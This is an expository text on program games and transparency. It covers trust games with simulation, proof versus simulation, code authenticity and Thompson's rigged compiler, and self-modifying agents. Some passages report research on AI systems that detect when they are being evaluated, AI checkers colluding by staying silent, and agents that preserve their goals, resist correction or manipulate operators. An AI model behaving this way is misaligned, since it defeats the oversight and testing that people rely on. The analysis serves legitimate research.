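In the trust game, Alice now has three options: walk away, trust Bob's robot blindly, or simulate it and trust it only if it is going to cooperate. Let d be the probability that Bob sends a robot that defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects

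- 0 from walking away,
- 20(1 - d) - 100d = 20 - 120d from trusting blindly,
- 20(1 - d) - c from simulating.

Alice will sometimes simulate and sometimes trust blindly only if both are worth the same to her. Setting the last two amounts equal gives 100d = c, so d = c/100.

Bob also has to be indifferent between his two robots. A cooperating robot always earns him 20. A defecting robot earns him 100 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it, so if she simulates with probability s, it earns him 100(1 - s) on average. Setting this equal to 20 gives s = 4/5.

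Alice's expected payoff is 20 - 1.2c. At a price of $5,000, Bob's robot defects 5% of the time and Alice makes $14,000 on average:

- The robot cooperates 95% of the time, which brings in $19,000 on average.
- It robs her 1% of the time, when it defects and she hasn't simulated it. This costs her $1,000 on average.
- She pays for the simulation 80% of the time, which costs $4,000 on average.

Bob makes $20,000. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

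Kovařík and colleagues use slightly different payoffs. Alice and Bob each get 25 if the robot cooperates, while Alice gets -100 and Bob gets 150 if it defects. At a price of 7, they find that Bob defects with probability 7/100 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6. The calculation above gives the same probabilities, since 100d = 7 gives d = 7/100 and 150(1 - s) = 25 gives s = 5/6. Alice's payoff is then 25 - 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, which also matches their result.

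Bob's robot can't always cooperate in this equilibrium. If it did, Alice would learn nothing useful from simulating it, so she would stop paying for the simulation and trust him blindly. Bob would then do better to send a robot that defects. He has to send one just often enough for the simulation to be worth its price.

Alice checks four times in five at any simulation price up to about $16,700, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At lower prices, Bob's robot defects less often, and at $1,000 it defects only 1% of the time. Above about $16,700, simulation is too expensive to support any cooperation.

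Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Any positive price also allows an equilibrium in which Alice walks away without simulating Bob's robot. For example, if simulation costs $5,000 and the robot defects at least 75% of the time, simulating it isn't worth the money. And if Alice always walks away, Bob loses nothing by sending such a robot.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation creates equilibria that are better for both players in a broad class of trust games, but simulation can also do harm. In the game below, Alice chooses the row and Bob the column.

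| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, so she plays Down and gets 2. If Bob is sure that Alice will simulate him, he can choose Right. Her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Simulation lets Bob commit to a move, so Alice would rather be unable to simulate him. In games where cooperation depends on the agent's privacy, simulation can leave both players worse off.

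### When the robot randomises

This analysis assumes that the simulation shows Alice exactly what the robot will do. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) consider robots that use random numbers she can't foresee, so simulation reveals only the probability that the robot will cooperate.

This is enough to destroy cooperation in the trust game. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If he instead sent one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would still trust it after simulating it. In fact, because she can't get back the money she paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time. Bob therefore sends one that cooperates about 83.5% of the time. Trusting it earns Alice only about $200 on average, so if the simulation costs $2,000, she won't pay for it, and without simulation she walks away. The same thing happens in every game where the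 robot sees the reader's move before it acts.

Alice can do better with a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can trust it partially, so that each player gets 10 if it cooperates, while Alice gets -25 and Bob gets 25 if it defects. The robot can't distinguish partial trust from full trust. If it cooperates with probability p, Alice expects 120p - 100 from full trust and 35p - 25 from partial trust, so she prefers full trust only when p is above 75/85, or about 88%. Bob earns much less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep p that high.

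In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot and sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and then either trusts it fully or walks away. The rest of the time, she trusts it partially without simulating it. When simulation costs $2,000, Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time, and Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

The failure in the original trust game also depends on Alice being free to decide after she has seen the result. In a program game, she can commit herself in advance. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player simulates the other twice, with different random numbers, and trusts them only if both runs cooperate. The same idea works here with more runs. Suppose Alice submits a program that runs Bob's robot four times and trusts it only if it cooperates every time. If the robot defects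 with probability d, Bob's expected payoff is

(1 - d)⁴ × (20 + 80d)

which is highest at d = 0. With only one run, he would do best to defect 3/8 of the time. Four runs are enough to make complete honesty his best choice, provided that running the robot is free and that Bob can see that Alice has committed herself to this rule.

### Simulation or proof?

The smaller ε is, the longer the grounded FairBot takes to run. Filan finds this wasteful because the two programs simulate each other for longer without producing any new information, whereas the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate takes the same effort every time. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could recognise that such a chain of simulations always ends in cooperation and skip it. The compiler would only need to recognise a few common patterns, not prove things in general.

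Searching for a proof alphabetically is very slow, so Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that mutual verification can be faster than mutual simulation if the programs first try statements that would break the loop of each reasoning about the other. But the details of the proof depend on how each program is written, so they acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the freedom to write programs differently. Their reply doesn't show that proof is fast between programs written by people who have never met.

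Whether simulation or proof works better also depends on the agent's code. A proof can skip steps that a simulation has to carry out, such as counting to a billion. If the agent never stops, a simulation without a time limit won't stop either, but a proof search with a fixed budget always will. But a single run immediately shows that DefectBot defects, which CUPOD can't prove with a tiny budget.

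Simulation works on a wider range of programs than proof does. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a reader who can run the network can still see what it does. A sealed copy that hides the code is enough, as long as it accepts the inputs the reader wants to try. But simulation can't always replace proof. An inspector can't simulate a company by running a copy of it, but may be able to work out from its rules what it would do.

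The most important difference is that a reader can learn from a program's code what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. If Alice only runs the length-checking program on a text of 150 characters and it cooperates, she still does not know what it will do with 250 characters.

If the agent has only a few possible inputs and doesn't randomise, the reader can try them all, and simulation is as conclusive as a proof. With random programs, the reader needs many runs to rule out even fairly common behaviour. A robot that defects 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of cooperating in all of 20 runs. To have a 95% chance of catching a robot that defects 1% of the time, Alice would need about 300 runs. If the code contains `random() < 0.01`, she can read the probability directly.

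A simulation also has to match the real game in everything that affects the agent. If the robot receives a date, a bank balance or a sign that it is being tested, Alice learns only what it does with the inputs she gave it. A proof can cover every possible input, including those she didn't think to try.

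## How does a reader know that the code shown is the code that acts?

Alice can prove that the code she is shown repays every loan, or run it a thousand times without seeing it default, and still lose her money because Bob's robot runs different code. Program games rule this out by assumption. Somebody collects the programs, gives each one the other's true source code, and runs exactly what the players submitted. Critics object that this adds a trusted third party to the prisoner's dilemma, and that without one, the code shown is worthless.

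The critics are right if the code Bob shows has no connection with the code he runs. But Alice can often get some assurance that the two are the same, and she doesn't need certainty.

### How much doubt can Alice afford?

In the trust game, Alice gains 20 (in thousands of dollars) if the robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, so she should trust it only if it cooperates with probability above 5/6. Suppose she has read Bob's code and concluded that it cooperates. She thinks the code is authentic with probability 0.9 and her analysis is right with probability 0.99. If the robot runs other code, she expects it to cooperate 20% of the time. Counting every mistake in her analysis as a defection, the probability that the robot cooperates is

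0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911

and trusting it earns her 120 × 0.911 - 100, or about 9.3, on average. With these figures, trusting the robot is worthwhile as long as the code is authentic with probability above about 0.8.

Once Alice has studied the code carefully, the main danger is that it is not the code that acts. Perfect analysis would raise her expected gain by only about $1,100, while a perfect guarantee that the code is authentic would raise it by about $9,500.

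The figure of 0.9 also depends on Bob, who decides whether to swap the code. A robot that robs Alice earns him 100 instead of 20. Suppose an inspection has probability q of catching a swap before Alice hands over the money, in which case she walks away. Swapping then earns Bob 100(1 - q) on average, which is more than 20 unless q is at least 4/5. If the inspection catches half of all swaps, a Bob who cares only about money will swap every time. A penalty after the theft can also deter him, if the penalty times the chance that he has to pay it is at least 80.

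### Who can vouch for the code?

Alice and Bob could give their programs to a referee who runs both. Alice then has to trust the referee, and Bob could offer the referee up to $80,000 to run a different program. Referees may also have interests of their own. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a result by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li that many standard auctions are infeasible when auctioneers can profit from the information they hold, unless something else commits them to the rules.

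A smart contract replaces the referee with a network of computers. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that these computers maintain together. They run the program and have to agree on the result, so no single operator can substitute another program. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect each other, as the programs in a program game do. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Its model ignores the fees for running a contract, but in practice these would make a long proof search very expensive.

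A smart contract also controls only what is on the blockchain. It can pay Alice from money that it holds, but Bob's robot needs her $100,000 to do business elsewhere. Bob could instead lock up a deposit of slightly more than $80,000 in the contract, which would give it to Alice if no repayment arrived by a deadline. He would then have no reason to rob her, and she would hardly need to read the robot's code. But a borrower who can set aside that much money may not need the loan.

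In hardware attestation, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. Alice computes the fingerprint of the program she has examined and checks that it matches the signed one. She has to trust that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody has extracted the key. The signature also doesn't show that the program controls anything. Bob could run the approved program on the chip and let a different program control his bank account, so Alice should insist that only the program on the chip can move the money. And if the approved program takes further instructions from a file, the fingerprint may not cover that file.

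Reputation can protect Alice without any check on the code. Suppose that after each loan, Bob has a probability δ of needing another one, and that nobody lends to him again after a theft. He expects to earn 20/(1 - δ) in total by dealing honestly and 100 by stealing, so honesty pays if δ is at least 4/5. This assumes that every later lender hears about the theft. If δ is 0.9, honesty still pays as long as lenders hear about at least four thefts in nine. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players, while legal contracts don't cover every case and cost money to enforce. A good reputation is evidence about how Bob behaves, but Alice can't tell from it which program he is running.

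Critch and colleagues argue that players often already have enough access to each other to play a program game. In a game played only once, players can reach a Nash equilibrium only if each somehow learns what to expect from the other. Whatever lets them learn this might often let them reveal enough of their internal structure as well. But a long conversation might convince Alice that she knows what Bob is planning without giving him any way to prove which program he will run.

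### From source code to machine code

Bob can be completely honest about his source code and still send a robot that does something else. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that betrays its users. Adapted to Bob's robot, it looks like this:

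```
def compile(source):
    if source == robot_source:
        return translate(defecting_robot)
    if source == clean_compiler_source:
        return my_machine_code
    return translate(source)
```

The rigged compiler translates most programs correctly, but when it compiles Bob's robot, it produces a robot that defects. When it compiles the source of a clean compiler, it produces another copy of itself. An attacker therefore has to install the rigged compiler only once and can then delete its source code. The trick relies on a program's ability to reproduce its own text, as a quine does. Thompson's version targeted the program that checks passwords at login.

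Alice could read the source code of both the robot and the compiler without finding anything wrong. She could also compile the robot's source herself and compare the result with the machine code that Bob runs. This would expose an ordinary swap, but if she used the same rigged compiler, her machine code would match Bob's and both copies would defect. Readers of a smart contract's source need to make the same comparison, because Ethereum stores the compiled program and not the source.

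David A. Wheeler later developed a test for rigged compilers. Alice uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the clean source of the first. She then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the first compiler has not been rigged and always produces the same output from the same source, she should get an exact copy of its machine code. A rigged compiler would pass only if the second compiler were rigged in a matching way. Alice still has to trust the processor and the software that starts it, but a fraud now needs more people to cooperate.

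### Seeing only part of the program

Players may be unable or unwilling to show their full code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Authentic code can also be useless to the reader. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's behaviour is stored in a huge set of numbers that other agents can't interpret. Researchers have therefore built several models to study how much players can achieve with less information.

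In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) call players translucent if they believe that, were they to change strategy, the other player might notice and change his too. *Translucent Players* (2016) applies this idea to social dilemmas, where the other player detects a change with probability α. Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but Bob will defect if he detects that Alice has switched to defection. Cooperating gives her 2 and switching gives her 3(1 - α), so she should cooperate if α is at least 1/3. If she thinks Bob intends to cooperate with probability β, the condition becomes αβ ≥ 1/3. The trust game needed a detection rate of 4/5 because Bob has much more to gain from a theft.

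Halpern and Pass also ask what players can do if they are all rational, all believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. They find that such players can use any strategy that survives repeated elimination. Each round removes every strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because it can earn 2 and defection can earn as little as 0. Some beliefs about detection would therefore justify cooperation, but rational players won't necessarily cooperate.

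In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues give each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are. In their main example, each player submits only a threshold. Each program receives the distance between the two thresholds plus its own random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is at most its threshold.

If both players submit 1, the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 1 - x, where x is at most 1/2. The distance is now x, so her program cooperates with probability 1 - 2x and Bob's with probability 1 - x. Her expected payoff is

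3(1 - x) - (1 - 2x) = 2 - x

so she loses by defecting more often, because Bob's program also defects more often. Larger reductions and increases also cost her money. Both players submitting 1 is therefore an equilibrium, as is any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 0 or below, the programs always defect, and this is an equilibrium too.

With a suitable measure of difference, such programs can reach any outcome that gives each player more than their threat point. The signal can even be a single bit that shows whether the other player has submitted the agreed program, which is equivalent to CliqueBot with someone else comparing the texts. More natural measures support fewer equilibria, so the players can choose among them more easily. For symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma used here, Oesterheld and colleagues give conditions under which only one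 equilibrium payoff is efficient, and it is the same for both players. One condition is that no program looks more similar to a given program than a copy of that program does.

Someone still has to guarantee that the number is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or evidence that the same code base generated both programs. The second is easier to obtain but weaker, because Bob could change a single line of the shared code so that his program defects where Alice's cooperates.

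### Changes that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information is useless if players can always make such changes unnoticed. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they might submit and whatever information it might receive, they can replace it with a program that

1. looks exactly the same to the other player's program, and
2. takes any action they like when it receives that information.

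If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither the players nor their programs randomise, the equilibrium outcomes of the program game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, with Alice's playing a and Bob's playing b, but Alice would earn more by playing x against b. She can then submit a program that plays x but looks the same to Bob's program as her original one. Bob's program receives the same information, so it still plays b, and Alice gains. But in an equilibrium she can't gain by switching, so a must be a best reply to b. The same argument applies to Bob, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the players can reach any such equilibrium by submitting programs that always play its actions.

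In the prisoner's dilemma, undetectable deviations rule out cooperation even if only one player has them. If Alice has them, her program defects in every equilibrium, and Bob's best response is to defect too. In the trust game, Alice walks away if Bob has undetectable deviations, because she can't trust him. This makes the critics' objection precise, since Bob always has undetectable deviations if he can show any code and run any other code. But if an inspection might catch him, the theorem no longer applies, and whether he swaps the code depends on how likely he is to be caught.

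Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to black-box testing, where Alice sees only how the robot responds to a set of test inputs. Bob can change the robot's response to every other input without her noticing, so testing can deter him only if the real loan looks just like a test to the robot. Duclaux and colleagues see the same problem in AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them. Detecting a test doesn't take much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then.

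Bob may also choose which results Alice sees. A robot that defects 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of cooperating in all 10 runs of a test, but if Bob secretly repeats the test 100 times, he has about a 94% chance of getting at least one perfect result. Alice should therefore discount a perfect result unless she knows how many tests he ran. Secret tests can also hurt the party that runs them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and reveal only some of the results. If selective disclosure could benefit the sender, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse than with a binding promise to run only the first.

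### Eight programs in a population

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated how much cooperation survives as programs learn less about each other. They used eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and the others run their opponent against simple programs:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
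- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

In the simulations, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. If xᵢ is the share of program i in the population, then

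dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average payoff of program i - average payoff of the population)

With full transparency, all 1,000 populations, each starting as a random mixture of the eight programs, ended in complete cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, and in 955 it survived together with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. It has at least a 1/9 share in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and it protects the programs that cooperate more readily. In a population that is two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DUPOC, a new DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DUPOC, so it averages 2, the same as the other programs. With a larger share of CooperateBots, DefectBot would start to spread.

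Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but none of these populations ended there. That result depends partly on the choice of programs. When the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. The second program gives DefectBot 3 points per meeting and DUPOC nothing.

Under partial transparency, each program receives only a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, with higher probabilities for programs that resemble the true opponent. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways, by how often two programs act differently and by how much their code differs. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so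 a level of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

Each program also has a caution level. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
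| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and resemblance in behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate about 20% of the time.

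For these results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that DUPOC can't prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails, though this is an open question. DUPOC therefore defects against DBot and EBot, although both cooperate with it. If DUPOC can prove this, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but under partial transparency there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation is possible at some low levels of transparency, impossible at intermediate levels, and possible again at higher levels.

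The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The true opponent always has the highest probability, because no other program resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. A program that picked the likeliest candidate would therefore identify its opponent at any transparency above 0. The eight programs instead treat their beliefs as uncertain, so the simulations show how cautious programs behave, not how much cooperation the information could support.

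### Who gains from being readable?

In the trust game, Bob wants Alice to be able to read his robot. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that he might simplify the robot or subsidise Alice's analysis, though she would be tempted to analyse it carelessly and keep some of the subsidy. If he wanted to harm her, he would withhold the details or make the code confusing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob gains nothing from being the only player whose code can be read. If his program can't read Alice's, she does best to defect whatever his code contains. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* similarly points out that no commitment by one player alone leads to mutual cooperation.

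In other games, players need some privacy to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some of these games, it's better for the reader to learn only the probabilities of the agent's moves than to learn the exact move.

Transparency can also benefit both players at other people's expense. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each system would individually gain by reporting the other, mutual cooperation means both stay silent. The people who rely on these checks may then want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

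Code can also reveal private information that a reader can use in bargaining. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases where a party that learns the other's private information will offer only the minimum the other would accept. It finds that in some equilibria, merely being able to disclose evidence leaves a party worse off, partly because the other party may treat silence as a bad sign.

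For example, suppose a buyer values a product at 100 and makes one final offer. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 70, and only the seller knows which. An offer of 20 earns the buyer 80 half the time, or 40 on average, while an offer of 70 always earns 30. The buyer therefore offers 20, and a seller whose cost is 70 doesn't sell, although both could have gained from a sale. If the seller's program revealed the cost, the buyer would offer exactly that amount, and the seller would make no profit at either cost.

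*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes programs that reveal private information only under certain conditions. The seller's program could reveal the seller's cost only to a buyer's program that will pay that cost plus 5. The seller then always earns 5, and the buyer earns 75 or 25, which averages 50 instead of 40. If the buyer submits a different program, the seller's program keeps the cost secret and the buyer averages 40 again.

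DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices and give conditions under which the players capture all the possible gains without a mediator. They also show how programs can implement the devices in an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. But the buyer must be able to verify the cost that the seller's program reveals. Otherwise, a seller whose cost is 20 could report 70, receive 75, and earn 55 instead of 5.

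## Does code predict an agent that can be rewritten?

On Monday, Alice may have perfect evidence that she is reading the code that runs Bob's robot, but she still doesn't know what code will run weeks later, when the robot is due to repay her. Suppose the robot would certainly repay her if nobody changed its code, but each day there is a 1% chance that somebody rewrites it to defect. After 18 days, the probability that the robot still cooperates is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83.5%. On the 19th day, that probability falls below the 5/6 (about 83.3%) that Alice needs before she should trust the robot.

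This calculation treats every change as an accident. Alice can often do better, because some changes follow from the code she has already read.

### Who does the rewriting?

The program below begins as the length-checking agent and later rewrites itself:

```
routine = '"C" if len(opponent_source) < 200 else "D"'
games = 0

def agent(opponent_source):
    global routine, games
    act = eval(routine)
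    games = games + 1
    if games == 3:
        routine = '"D"'
    return act
```

The function `eval` runs the text stored in `routine`. The agent applies the usual length check for three games, then replaces the routine with one that always defects. A reader who looks only at the current routine will wrongly expect the agent to cooperate with a 150-character opponent in the fourth game. Following the whole program and knowing the value of `games` is enough to predict every game correctly.

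So persistence, the condition that nobody changes the code between the reading and the act, isn't necessary to predict the act with certainty. If the code contains the rule for its own rewriting, the original code and its inputs still determine what the agent does. A programmer could get the same behaviour without any rewriting, by counting the games and using the length check only in the first three. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the term "effective policy" for an agent's outward behaviour with the self-modification taken out. Rewriting does make proofs harder, because a proof about the current routine no longer applies once the routine changes. The reader has to prove something about every version that the program could turn into.

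An input may trigger the change. If the condition is `if "upgrade" in opponent_source`, the reader knows both routines but needs the input to tell which one will run. If the last assignment is `routine = opponent_source`, the next opponent's source code determines what the agent does from then on, so the agent's present code is almost useless for predicting later games. The same is largely true of software that installs updates from the internet.

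Bob can also edit the file himself. Alice can't tell from the program whether he will, so she has to predict Bob's behaviour by asking whether he has access to the robot and what he would gain by changing it.

### Rewriting before and after the reading

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent's payoff therefore depends on whether it rewrites itself before or after the predictor reads its code.

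| What the agent does | What the reader expects | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes and never changes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Rewrites itself before the reading to take one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Rewrites itself after the reading to take one box, unforeseen | Both boxes | $0 |
| Shows one-boxing code and later switches, unforeseen | One box | $1,001,000 |
| Shows one-boxing code and later switches, foreseen | Both boxes | $1,000 |

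Compared with taking one box, a late switch to taking both gains the agent $1,000 if the reader doesn't foresee it and loses $999,000 if the reader does. If the reader foresees the switch with probability q, the agent earns 1,001,000 - 1,000,000q dollars on average, which exceeds the $1,000,000 from taking one box only if q is below 1 in 1,000. A reader who studies the whole program will very likely foresee a switch written into the code.

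An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses acts by their effects, so it will rewrite its code to influence a predictor only if the predictor has not read it yet. Suppose the agent learns at nine o'clock that a predictor will read its code at ten and offer it the boxes at noon. If it rewrites itself before ten to take only the opaque box, the predictor will put $1,000,000 in that box, so the agent would pay up to $999,000 for the change. At eleven, the same change would not affect what is in the boxes, and the agent would lose the $1,000 in the clear one.

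Whether a rewrite affects a prediction depends on when the predictor reads the code, not on when the agent chooses. If another predictor copied the agent's code at eight and will also offer it two boxes at noon, the rewrite at nine can't affect that copy. The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box from the predictor who reads its code at ten and both boxes from the predictor who read it at eight. Demski and colleagues object that CDT recommends its own replacement, which they regard as a kind of inconsistency. Other decision theories recommend taking one box without any rewriting.

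### The baron and the countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, an online post, sets out a model of blackmail by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron demands money to keep it secret, although revealing it would ruin him too. The baron's payoff comes first:

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | -90, -110 | -100, -100 |
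| Baron stays silent | 10, -10 | 0, 0 |

The countess and the baron exchange source code, then she decides whether to pay, and he responds. He has four tactics: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she refuses. His program runs hers on each tactic and picks the one with the best result for him. Her program works out his tactic, treats it as fixed, and chooses the better reply. She pays only if he picks the last tactic, because she then loses 10 by paying instead of 100 by refusing. The baron therefore picks that tactic and gets 10.

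The baron's advantage depends on the countess treating his tactic as a fact that she can't influence. They can't both have this advantage. But her brother could have it over the baron by threatening to shoot him if he blackmails her.

Readers of the post asked what would happen if the countess had already committed never to pay. One commenter replied that whoever commits first wins. Another objected that nobody commits "first", because an agent's source code already determines whether it will pay, and the agent can only carry out that code. Others pointed out that a program can edit its own file, recompile it and run the result. In their view, a baron who turns himself into a blackmailer this way has become a different agent. The objector answered that the edited code matters only for what it reveals about the original.

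The two sides are answering different questions. The countess needs the baron's current code to predict whether he will reveal the affair, but she needs his original code to know whether a policy of refusing would have prevented the threat, because the original code caused the rewrite.

The original code can be very useful to her. Suppose 80% of barons are strategic and turn themselves into blackmailers only if they expect to be paid, while the other 20% will make the threat and carry it out either way.

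- If she pays everyone, every baron blackmails her and she loses 10.
- If she refuses everyone, the strategic barons leave her alone, but the others reveal the affair, and she loses 20 on average.
- If she can tell them apart and pays only the stubborn ones, she loses 2 on average.

One commenter proposed a rule of this last type. But the rule gives a strategic baron a reason to erase his old code, since the same blackmailing program could have come from many originals. If the countess can't recover his history, her best policy with these numbers is to pay everyone.

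The baron's threat also works only if his code stays the same. Once the countess has refused to pay, revealing the affair leaves him 100 worse off, so he would gain by rewriting himself into someone who stays silent. If she expects him to do that, she won't pay.

### Would an agent keep its own goals?

Bob could keep his robot's code from changing by storing it in memory that nobody can overwrite, but then he couldn't correct mistakes in it. A capable agent may also find ways around this protection. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) mentions manipulating the human operator and exploiting bugs.

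Code is also more likely to persist if the agent has no reason to change it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self pursues them too. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this for agents that rewrite themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. Such an agent doesn't change its utility function, which scores how good each possible history is.

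Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the conclusion depends on how the agent values its future. In their example, a chess program gets a reward for winning and enters its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1. Suppose it now wins 60% of its games and would win 1% after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. There are three ways it could compare the two futures:

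| Type of agent | Utility function used | Who it assumes will play | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Its present program | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its future program | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make this change or any other, including one that damages it. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

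A reader can use this result to predict the agent's goal, but it is less useful for predicting the agent's code. The realistic chess program might replace its search routine with a faster one, or choose a different move that is equally good. It might also remove code that its programmers wanted to keep. For example, many learning programs occasionally try a random move to discover something new. If these moves lower the score the program expects, a realistic agent may delete the routine that makes them. It will also resist its programmers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

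The theorem assumes that self-modification affects the agent's surroundings only through its later acts. That assumption fails whenever somebody reads the code and responds to it. In Newcomb's problem, the rewrite itself changes what the predictor puts in the box. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, another online post, gives a more everyday example, in which a mother offers to pay for her child's lunch if the child, a self-modifying agent, makes itself feel repelled by the thought of eating animals. She can tell whether it has really changed. The child may have a good reason to accept even if it would never have made the change otherwise. An agent that would otherwise keep a goal may therefore change it when someone who can read its code offers it something in return.

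### Small mistakes that grow

The agents in that theorem are perfectly rational. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if agents are only nearly rational. Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit received n steps from now is worth γⁿ today. The total discounted value it can expect is therefore at most 1/(1 - γ).

Suppose the agent's choices can fall short of the best possible value by up to ε, measured from the start. If it changes itself in a way that loses δ at step t, the loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent can therefore make the change whenever γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. In the worst case, the loss at step t is

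min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 - γ))

With γ = 0.9, the agent can expect at most 10 units. If ε is 0.1, it can lose only 0.1 units at the first step, but about 0.8 by the 21st, about 6.8 by the 41st, and all 10 by the 45th. An agent that cares less about the future can deteriorate faster. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, it can lose everything by the sixth step.

Agents that always choose the option they judge best, but have slightly wrong information, don't deteriorate in this way. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, its loss with γ = 0.9 is at most 0.2 units. If its beliefs about the world are off by at most 1%, its loss is at most about 1.7 units. These agents keep making the same kind of mistake forever, but they never choose a change that looks worse to them. The loss from using the wrong discount factor doesn't grow either.

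Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and that a nearly rational agent need not perform so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. But a reader who wants a guarantee has to consider the worst case. If a self-modifying agent sometimes chooses badly, a guarantee based on its original code weakens with every step, and the reader has to inspect the code again to renew the guarantee.

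### Can an agent trust its successor?

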